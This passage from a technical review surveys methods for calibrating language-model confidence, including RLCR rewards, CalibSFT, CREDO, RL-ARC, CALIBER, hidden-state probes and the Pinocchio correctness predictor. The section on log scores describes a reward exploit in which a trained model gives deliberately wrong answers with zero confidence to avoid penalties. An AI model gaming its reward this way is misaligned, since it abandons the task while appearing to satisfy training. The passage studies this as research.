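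The formula also implies that the same gain in accuracy adds less to the expected reward on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

### Why a log score can backfire

The logarithmic score also makes honest confidence the best choice for any given answer. If it replaces the squared error, an honest model expects

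p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0 at p = 0, falls to −0.31 near p = 0.27, and becomes positive only above p = 0.65. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 50% yields −0.19 on average, while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a stated confidence of 0 yields 0.

A larger bonus for correctness shrinks this range but can't remove it. Let S(c, Z) be the penalty for stating c when the outcome is Z, and λ the bonus for a correct answer. The expected reward of an honest model then rises with p at the rate

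λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

For the squared error with λ = 1, the rate is 1 − (1 − 2p) = 2p, which is never negative. For the log score, it is λ − ln((1 − p)/p), and the second term grows without limit as p approaches 0. The rate is therefore negative when p is below 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 0.27 for λ = 1 and 0.007 for λ = 5.

Damani and colleagues compared the log score with squared error in a guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then either predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. With squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

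The exploit did not appear when they trained with the log score on ordinary questions. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the squared error. Using the log score therefore does not always lead to the exploit, but the risk grows with the share of questions the model is likely to get wrong.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tests

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with paragraphs of text. They removed both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and one of the two from another third, so that the training data would include questions the model could only guess at.

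On the ordinary HotpotQA test, RLCR gave almost the same accuracy as the correctness-only reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%), but ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37 and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. The RLCR model's prompt also told it to discuss its doubts before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Adding that discussion to the correctness-only model reduced its ECE only to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE only to 0.09. RLCR improved ECE less for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness-only reward.

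The average ECE on six tests unlike the training data was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the correctness-only reward. These averages don't show a pattern that appears in the individual test results.

| Test | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE, correctness-only reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
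| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA, and worst calibrated on the hardest test, SimpleQA, and the easiest, CommonsenseQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy was 12% and ECE was 0.34, so most of the error must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 91% and ECE was 0.30, so most of the error must be underconfidence. If nearly all of the error on each test went in one direction, mean confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points.

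The correctness-only model did better on CommonsenseQA, but by coincidence. Damani and colleagues explain that it gave a confidence of 85% to 100% on every test, and it was right about 90% of the time on this one.

### Rarely used values get little training

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness within mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and tested it on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, a harder set of quantitative problems. Accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The model was overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath and slightly underconfident on MATH-500.

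Their explanation starts from the fact that reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model actually tries. Suppose the model chooses among confidence values c₁, c₂ and so on with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. For an answer that is correct with probability p, the part of the expected reward that depends on the choice is uᵢ = −(cᵢ − p)². Let J be the average of these rewards, weighted by the probabilities. If ηᵢ is the logit that determines πᵢ, the gradient, which sets the size of the training step, is

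∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

The factor πᵢ makes the gradient tiny for a value the model rarely states, however good that value is. Suppose a question is hard, with p = 0.2, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of its attempts and 0.2 in the other 1%. The average reward J is −0.485, so the gradient for the correct value is 0.01 × 0.485 = 0.005. If the model stated both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.12, about 25 times as large.

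In practice, the model makes a limited number of attempts at each question. With eight attempts, a confidence value that has a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of never appearing. The model can still increase its reward by shifting among the values it already uses, for example by saying 0.8 more often and 0.95 less often. This lowers the average calibration error without giving hard questions a confidence that fits them.

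The derivation applies to one answer at a time and treats each value's logit as separate. A real model uses the same parameters for different questions and numbers, so learning to say 0.3 on one question can make the model more likely to say 0.3 on another. The derivation therefore shows why learning is slow, not that it is impossible.

Measurements during training support it. With RLCR and two similar methods, the model used on average fewer than 5.3 different confidence values in eight attempts at a question. After RLCR, the three most common values still accounted for about two thirds of the answers on the mathematics tests.

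Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC fell during training with all three methods, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. They conclude that the model did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their final tests don't fully support this, since average AUROC on eight mathematics tests was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR.

### CalibSFT

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. It is a four-step form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts.

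1. The original model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers. The success rate q is the share that are correct.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate and its own mark, 0.5q + 0.5Z. If the model solves a question in 10 of 50 attempts, q is 0.2, so the correct answers get a target of 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.1.
3. The researchers select 349 answers for each of 100 target values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never.
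4. The model learns the target confidence from all of these answers, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the correct ones.

The success rate q gives the model a signal of how hard the question is, and the mark separates right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over all the answers to a question, the target equals q, as it should, but for a single answer it is biased towards q. A wrong answer to a question with q = 0.9 gets a target of 0.45, even if its reasoning contains an obvious mistake.

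In a smaller experiment on the mathematics tests, the equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the mark alone and 0.73 for the success rate alone. With more than half the weight on the success rate, a wrong answer to an easy question could get a higher target than a correct answer to a hard one.

The table compares RLCR starting from the original Qwen3-8B with RLCR starting from the CalibSFT version. All the training questions were mathematical. NQ-Open and PopQA, like TriviaQA, test factual knowledge.

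| Test | Accuracy after RLCR alone | ECE, RLCR alone | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR | AUROC, RLCR alone | AUROC, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.787 | 0.822 |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.765 | 0.899 |
| AIME 2024 | 59% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.936 | 0.924 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.817 | 0.815 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.616 | 0.730 |
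| AIME 2026 | 48% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| NQ-Open | 23% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.705 | 0.722 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.769 | 0.766 |

ECE fell on every test in the table. CalibSFT raised confidence on MATH-500, where it had been too low, and lowered it on MinervaMath, where it had been too high. AUROC fell on half of the tests, by at most 1.6 points. MinervaMath and AIME 2026 were about equally hard for the model, but its AUROC after RLCR alone was 0.62 on one and 0.94 on the other. As with agreement scores, how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones therefore depends on more than the failure rate.

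The hardest tests still had large errors. On NQ-Open, mean confidence fell from about 76% to 55% at most, but accuracy was 24%. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence across the eight mathematics tests rose from 0.77 to 0.96, which is useful evidence that the model now puts the tests in roughly the right order. But the correlation could be perfect even if confidence fell by only one point for every ten points of accuracy.

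Across five reward methods and 16 tests, CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 cases. One exception was DROP, an easy reading test, when the model was trained with DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately. ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.14, although AUROC improved from 0.59 to 0.76. The low ECE before CalibSFT was misleading, because the model's confidence merely clustered around its overall accuracy on that test.

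Reinforcement learning is still necessary after CalibSFT. With CalibSFT alone, average AUROC on the eight tests outside mathematics fell from 0.66 to 0.61. On GSM8K, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31 while accuracy stayed at about 95%, so the model became severely underconfident on easy problems. A likely cause is that CalibSFT uses equal numbers of answers for every target value, which makes low confidence scores much more common in training than they would be on an easy test.

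Adding CalibSFT to RLCR also more than doubles the total compute. RLCR takes 127 GPU-hours, and the CalibSFT fine-tuning adds only 8.8, or about 7% of that, but generating 50 answers to every question takes another 147. Generating ten answers per question would reduce this step to about 32 GPU-hours, and other training runs with the same model can reuse the answers.

### Reading the number instead of sampling it

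CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, avoids the problem of rarely used numbers because the model never writes one. After the answer, the model reaches a position reserved for its confidence. The researchers set aside two tokens, H for high and L for low, and calculate

C = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

The result can be any number between 0 and 1 and is the same every time for the same text, whereas a written number varies from one attempt to the next. This variation increases the expected error. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. If a model outputs 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always output 0.8.

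The more important difference is in training. A reward only scores the number the model wrote. CREDO applies the squared error directly to C, so the gradient gives the direction and size of the correction without the model having to try other values. The target combines the answer's mark with the success rate over the group of attempts, as in CalibSFT.

CREDO can still learn slowly when C starts close to 0 or 1. For a target t, the gradient is proportional to 2(C − t) · C(1 − C), and C(1 − C) is close to zero at those extremes. If the target is 0.2, the gradient is about eight times smaller at C = 0.99 than at C = 0.9. But CREDO's learning doesn't depend on a rare number appearing by chance.

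Fan and colleagues tried to separate the two advantages by applying a similar calculation to models already trained with rewards. They averaged over the probabilities of the digits the model could have written, instead of taking the number it wrote. For RLCR on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.852, but ECE hardly changed, going from 0.159 to 0.163. The digit probabilities therefore contained some ranking information that the written number lost, but using them didn't improve calibration. The calculation requires access to the digit probabilities but no further training.

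### Adding a confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the written number but change the reward. The model states its confidence C in the answer and a second confidence, r, that its reasoning is sound. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty:

- λ₁(C − r)² if the answer is correct
- λ₂r² if the answer is incorrect

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model's confidence in its reasoning is low, and the second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

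With these penalties, however, honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward. Suppose both weights equal λ, and the model knows only that its answer has a probability p of being correct. The best value of r is then pC, and substituting it into the expected reward gives a best stated confidence of

C = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

The best confidence for the model to state is below p, its chance of being right, unless p is 0 or 1. With λ = 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 0.4, and one with a 90% chance by stating 0.83. The penalty therefore encourages some underconfidence, which can offset the overconfidence that models show on unfamiliar tasks. This may explain part of RL-ARC's advantage on those tasks, but it would worsen calibration on tasks where the model is already underconfident.

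CalibSFT, CREDO and RL-ARC can each be compared with RLCR because each study trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR as well. The table gives the average ECE over several tests.

| Method | Familiar tests: RLCR | Familiar tests: new method | Unfamiliar tests: RLCR | Unfamiliar tests: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| CREDO | 0.159 | 0.094 | 0.170 | 0.117 |
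| RL-ARC | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The familiar tests are all mathematical. CREDO's unfamiliar tests are too, but the models tested on them were trained only on programming. CREDO's result on the familiar tests comes from a single training run, while the RLCR result beside it is an average of three.

The rows can't be used to rank the three methods, because the training questions and tests differ. RLCR's error alone ranges from 0.17 to 0.31 on unfamiliar tests. CREDO also changes how the model learns to answer, by giving more weight to attempts whose outcome the model's confidence failed to predict. CREDO's accuracy on the familiar tests was 75%, compared with 68% for RLCR, and a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident.

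On familiar tests, RL-ARC improved mainly in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.76 for RLCR. The difference was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B (0.60 compared with 0.58), so this gain may depend on the model.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A single confidence score has to reflect both how hard the question is and how good the particular answer is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by having the model state one confidence after reading the question and another after reasoning and answering. The first estimates P(Z = 1 | x), which is one minus the question's difficulty for that model. Answer-free confidence estimation elicits nearly the same estimate, but CALIBER trains the model to give it.

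If the model solves a question in three of ten attempts, the target for the first number is 0.3 in all ten. The target for the second number is 1 in the three successful attempts and 0 in the other seven. Training adds a squared-error term for each number to the usual reward for a correct answer.

Finlay and colleagues argue that a target must match what the model has seen when it gives the number. This matters most for the second number, where a target of 0.3 for every answer would train the model to ignore whether its reasoning had gone well. For the first number, using each attempt's own mark would be less harmful than their argument suggests. The model hasn't yet written an answer, so with either target it minimizes the average squared error by stating its success rate. Using the group's success rate mainly makes the training signal less noisy.

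The researchers tested CALIBER on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, comparing it with methods that state only one confidence and use the same training procedure. On a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, CALIBER's ECE with the smaller model was 52.5% lower than that of the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. CALIBER also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, which were unlike the training data, but not on SimpleQA. Matching the targets to the two positions helped most on these unfamiliar tests.

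The difference between a model's confidence before and after reasoning is also informative. A model might give a question 0.3 before reasoning and 0.9 afterwards because it found a solution it could check. It might give another question 0.9 both times because the question looked easy from the start. A correction based only on the final 0.9 would treat the two answers alike. With the first number as well, researchers could test whether the two answers are equally likely to be right.

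## Predictors trained on answers marked right or wrong

A correctness predictor learns from a model's past answers, each marked right or wrong. Training it leaves the model unchanged, unlike the reward-based training in the previous section. On questions like those in its training data, a predictor can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. It is less reliable on unfamiliar questions, and it can't learn to recognize mistakes unless the training data contain enough of them.

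### Two designs

A probe reads the answering model's hidden states. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it passes to the next layer. If h is the hidden state at one chosen token, the usual probe calculates

C = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a shift, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training finds the w and b that minimize log loss on the marked answers. A probe is like Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. If it is applied to the hidden state just after the question, it can only estimate whether the model will answer correctly. If it is applied after the answer, it can also use information about what the model wrote.

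The other design is a separate language model that reads the question and the answer as text. Developers train it with log loss too, applied to the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| | Probe | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hidden state of the answering model | Text of the question and the answer |
| Trained part | One weight per number in the hidden state | Some or all of a language model |
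| Output | σ(w · h + b) | Probability of "yes" as the next token |
| Access needed | The answering model's internals | Only its answers |
| Use with another answering model | Needs new training | Possible without new training |

### Probes on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA's misconception questions are a good test of what probes add, because token entropy and semantic entropy were close to chance on them. Cho and colleagues trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On held-out questions, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Each question came with both correct and incorrect answers, so a probe that only recognized hard questions would have scored about 0.5.

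The probes needed few marked answers. For GPT-2, the smallest model, an even simpler rule compared each hidden state with the average states for right and wrong answers. This rule reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 marked answers and 0.76 with 100.

However, a probe trained only on misconceptions was nearly useless on other questions. Averaged over three ordinary sets, covering science, common sense and fact-checking, its AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across the eight models tested. On HaluEval it ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, so the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.99. The hidden states therefore did contain information about correctness, but the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns.

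Training on several data sets together recovered much of the lost performance. For the five instruction-tuned models, average AUROC on a data set left out of training rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models stayed at 0.56 or below. All of the answers came from the data sets rather than the models, so the experiment doesn't show how well probes detect a model's own mistakes.

### Pinocchio

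Probes don't work for commercial models that hide their internals. Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio for this case by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that reads both text and images. The input contains the name of the test, the name of the answering model, the question and the answer, followed by a request to choose between "no" and "yes" on whether the answer is correct. With z for the logits of these two options, the confidence score is

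C = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_no) + e^(z_yes))

The training data consist of 32,419 marked answers from seven models. Four are recent and strong (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three are weaker (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Since strong models make few mistakes on many older tests, the researchers looked for tests on which such models get between 20% and 80% right. They chose 20 tests, 11 of which use images. A few fell outside the range, with accuracy of 17% on Humanity's Last Exam and 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

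The main comparison uses 1,953 answers to questions that Pinocchio had not seen in training.

| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini asked to judge the answer | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
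| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio's lower Brier score comes from better discrimination, although its ECE is not the lowest. Isotonic regression made stated confidence almost perfectly calibrated on average, but the corrected scores still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The result for GPT-5-mini indicates that a capable model can't predict correctness this well just by reading the answer. Pinocchio does better because it was trained on marked answers, and the number of those answers matters more than the predictor's size. Pinocchio reached 91% of its full AUROC with 2,000 answers and 96% with 5,000. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861, about the same as the full model. A model that small could solve few of these problems itself, so Pinocchio probably recognizes the kinds of questions and answers where errors are common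 instead of checking the work.

### Hard questions or wrong answers

A predictor can get a high AUROC by recognizing hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues took the 397 questions that at least one source model got right and at least one got wrong, calculated AUROC separately within each question, and averaged the results. Pinocchio got 0.726, while a score that ignores the answer would get 0.5, so Pinocchio does respond to the answers. Its overall AUROC was higher, at 0.863, which suggests that much of its overall performance comes from knowing which questions are hard.

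Some of the 0.726 could come from recognizing which model wrote the answer, since stronger models are right more often. But AUROC was still 0.705 when each answer was attached to the names of the other models that had answered the question, so the name in the input explains little of the result. Pinocchio could still recognize a strong model by its writing style. It does more than detect cautious language, because adding or removing words like "maybe" changed overall AUROC by less than 0.02.

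Removing the model's name lowered Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.850, and removing the test's name as well lowered it to 0.813. The test's name acts as a difficulty label because Pinocchio can learn from its training data how often models got that test's questions right. Questions from real users have no such label, so 0.813 is the better guide to performance in practice.

### Uneven results across tests

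Hayes and colleagues write that Pinocchio is weakest on the hardest tests, where even correct answers contain hedges, but their results don't clearly show this. AUROC was 0.724 on tests where the models got at least 65% right, 0.909 on those between 40% and 65%, and 0.840 on those below 40%. Across individual tests, accuracy had almost no relation to AUROC.

| Test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
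| LiveBench (mathematics, code, reasoning) | 64% | 0.958 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 21% | 0.773 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 17% | 0.766 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71% | 0.653 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 88% | 0.630 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, questions with images | 19% | 0.557 |

Each row is based on 58 to 120 answers, so small differences mean little. Another analysis in the paper gives an AUROC of 0.616 instead of 0.766 for the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

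The mistakes also differ between tests. On both parts of Humanity's Last Exam, 50% to 63% of the few correct answers got a score below 0.2. On GPQA and tests of chemistry and professional reasoning, 17% to 22% of the wrong answers got a score above 0.8. Someone who accepts only high scores would therefore reject many of the correct answers on the exam and accept many wrong ones in specialist fields where the models are usually right.

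### New models and 100 marked answers

Pinocchio's ranking also worked well on models not used in its training. Its average AUROC on 13 of them was 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This depended on including weaker models in training. With answers from only the four strong models, average AUROC on 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding the other two raised it to 0.814. The additions also enlarged the training set, so the variety of models may not account for the whole gain.

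The probabilities carried over less well to four unseen open-weight models, where ECE averaged 0.259. Marking 100 answers from each model and fitting a calibration map to them reduced average ECE to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression.

They also retrained Pinocchio with one group of subjects left out at a time and tested it on that group. ECE was 0.271, and Platt scaling with about 100 marked answers reduced it to 0.050. The ranking also became worse and, as expected, recalibration did not restore it.

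Leaving out individual tests lowered performance much less. With five tests left out at a time, AUROC was 0.875 on the omitted tests and 0.877 on the others. The remaining tests still covered similar subjects and a wide range of difficulty.

These maps use only the score, so errors on easy and hard questions can still cancel out. Hayes and colleagues report ECE after recalibration for whole sets of answers, not by question difficulty. A hundred marked answers may be enough to correct the average, but the study doesn't show that they are enough for each difficulty band.

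### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open-weight models and factual multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. This made it possible to read the probability of each option directly. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option, and its consistency as

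consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

They trained a copy of each model, together with a probe on its final hidden state, to predict this accuracy before answering. The loss was based on squared error. The training and test questions covered different topics, chosen so that each model's accuracy was similar on both. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the method of reading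 confidence changed along with the training.

After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its predictions of its accuracy on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

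Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test questions, multiplications by a one-digit number, were very similar to the training questions, which included additions and subtractions with one-digit numbers and multiplications by larger ones. When tested on medicine and other subjects, models trained on arithmetic made predictions that followed consistency again.

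Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the predictions matched consistency rather than accuracy. The models learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned their accuracy on particular kinds of questions later, and this knowledge generalized little to other kinds.

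The probe's predictions still followed consistency on the non-arithmetic questions when the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Consistency tracking therefore doesn't depend on reading the final hidden state, from which the model calculates the option probabilities and where the probe could simply have picked them up. At the halfway point, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the closer match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

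On an unfamiliar task, a predictor of this kind works much like an agreement score and also misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one option on every question in a new subject, but that option is correct only half the time. A predictor that follows consistency gives every answer about 88%, so it is overconfident by nearly 40 percentage points and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The same predictor would work well on a subject where the model spreads its probability across several options when it is likely to be wrong. Good calibration on familiar questions doesn't show which of these will happen on a new subject.

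This finding may not apply to every predictor. The models in the study judged each question before answering and had access only to their own internal states. Pinocchio reads the answer and has learned from other models' mistakes, so it could in principle catch an error that the answering model makes with complete confidence. It did much better than semantic entropy on the 700 hard questions discussed earlier, but those came from tests that were also in its training data. Yax and colleagues also used fairly small models, and longer reasoning might give a model more evidence about its mistakes.

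### Too few mistakes to learn from

A predictor needs examples of both right and wrong answers. If every training answer is correct, the log loss keeps falling as the scores approach 1, so the predictor learns to score everything close to 1. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) showed this with Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained only on correct answers to easy questions had a Brier score of 0.74 on GPQA, where the model got 25% right. Giving every answer a score of 1 would have resulted in 0.75. When a tenth of the training answers were wrong, the Brier score improved to 0.54.

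Hard questions with known answers would supply more mistakes, but they are expensive to write. According to Hager and colleagues, 398 GPQA questions cost about $120,000, or roughly $300 each. Such questions also stop supplying mistakes once models learn to answer them. Hayes and colleagues found that questions with images, which strong models still often get wrong, can partly replace them. Adding image questions to 1,000 text examples raised Pinocchio's AUROC on text questions from 0.730 to 0.789. With 2,500 text examples, the gain was only 0.024.

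Hager and colleagues create mistakes by impairing a copy of the model until it fails on questions it would normally get right.

1. They impair a copy of the model in one of two ways. Dropout randomly switches off part of the model's internal signal while it works. Unlearning changes the model's weights to make its correct answers to a set of easy science questions less likely.
2. The impaired copy answers 1,000 easy questions, and a program marks the answers.
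3. They train a probe to predict these marks from the copy's hidden states.
4. They apply the probe to the hidden states of the original model, whose answers and accuracy stay the same.

The impairment has to be strong enough to cause mistakes but weak enough for the copy's hidden states to resemble the original's. As the researchers increased dropout, results on hard questions first improved and then worsened. Since the method assumes that no marked hard questions are available for choosing the dropout setting, they picked the one at which the probe's scores on easy questions varied most.

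The table gives the ECE of probes that read the hidden state after the answer. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are hard tests, and ARC-Easy has grade-school science questions.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.179 |
| GPQA | Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 0.610 | 0.324 | 0.533 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 55% | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.237 |
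| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 0.406 | 0.176 | 0.274 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 68% | 0.261 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.199 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| ARC-Easy | Phi-4 | 98% | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.181 |

Dropout and unlearning both reduced ECE in every hard case in the table. When probes that read the state before the answer are included, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 hard cases and unlearning in 10. The improvement was mainly in calibration, since dropout lowered AUROC in six of the 12 cases and unlearning in eight. On ARC-Easy, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six cases and unlearning in only one. This makes unlearning safer where most questions are easy, although it takes much more computation.

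The gains on hard tests are large partly because the ordinary probes were so bad. In 10 of the 12 hard cases, using the model's overall accuracy on the test as the estimate for every answer would have produced a better Brier score than any of the probes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody would know that accuracy without marked answers from the hard test, but it shows that the probes gave little information about individual answers.

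For some models, the method also lowered confidence on both easy and hard questions. If nearly all of the error on each test went in one direction, the dropout probe for Phi-4 had a mean confidence of about 80% on both ARC-Easy and GPQA, although accuracy differed by 43 points, while the ordinary probe's means were about 97% and 95%. Dropout therefore seems to have lowered Phi-4's confidence without making it respond more to difficulty. It did better for Llama 3.1 8B, where the same calculation gives a mean confidence of about 73% on ARC-Easy and 43% on GPQA.

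Artificial mistakes used to train probes have to resemble real ones. Training probes to recognize ambiguous questions, which are easy to find or write, improved the Brier score in only eight of the 12 hard cases and often lowered AUROC sharply. The hidden states associated with unclear questions apparently differ from those associated with missing knowledge.

### Training at one level of difficulty

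The ordinary probes in the last table were trained on easy questions and failed on hard ones. It would be useful to know how quickly a predictor gets worse as the gap in difficulty grows, and whether one trained on hard questions also fails on easy ones. The closest systematic evidence is about how well models answer questions, not how well they predict correctness. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, which they estimated from the results of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. They then fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine groups.

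Accuracy improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training questions. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse on easy ones. On GSM8K, however, the Qwen models improved across a fairly wide range of difficulty, while the Llama models mostly did not.

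These results are only indirect evidence about confidence, because Kordi and colleagues measured whether models gave correct answers and did not collect confidence scores. Judging an answer is also a different task from producing one, and a linear probe has far fewer parameters to fit than a fully fine-tuned model. The study gives reason to suspect that a predictor trained in one difficulty band will do badly in distant ones, but it doesn't show how badly. A direct test would train a predictor on marked answers from each band in turn and measure its ECE and AUROC in all the others.

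More immediately, the study implies that fine-tuning a model could make its existing correctness predictor less reliable. If fine-tuning raises accuracy on questions of one difficulty and lowers it on others, the old marks no longer describe how the model does on the same questions. A predictor fitted to those marks could then become underconfident where accuracy rose and overconfident where it fell.

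## Estimating how hard a task is for a model

Separate calibration maps for easy and hard tasks help only if the system can estimate how hard a new task is before anyone grades the answer. Measuring difficulty directly requires running the model on the task several times and grading every attempt, but anyone who can do that already knows which answers are right. An adaptive method therefore needs a signal that predicts the model's failure rate on a task without grading its answers to that task.

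| Signal | Cost for a new task | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A person's time | The task | People and models find different things hard |
| Past success on similar tasks | Almost nothing | Marked answers to earlier tasks | No earlier task may resemble the new one |
| Spread of repeated answers | Often 5 to 20 extra answers | The text of the answers | A mistake the model always makes looks easy |
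| Hidden-state probe | Very little | The model's internals and marked answers | It gets worse on unfamiliar tasks |
| Response length | Nothing extra | The response or its token count | Its meaning changes with the type of question |
| Features of the task text | A short analysis by other models | The text, and known difficulties of earlier tasks | It transfers poorly to new kinds of test |

### Item response theory

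Raw success rates are hard to compare when different models attempted different tasks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, solves this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task from the same set of marks. The chance of success is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

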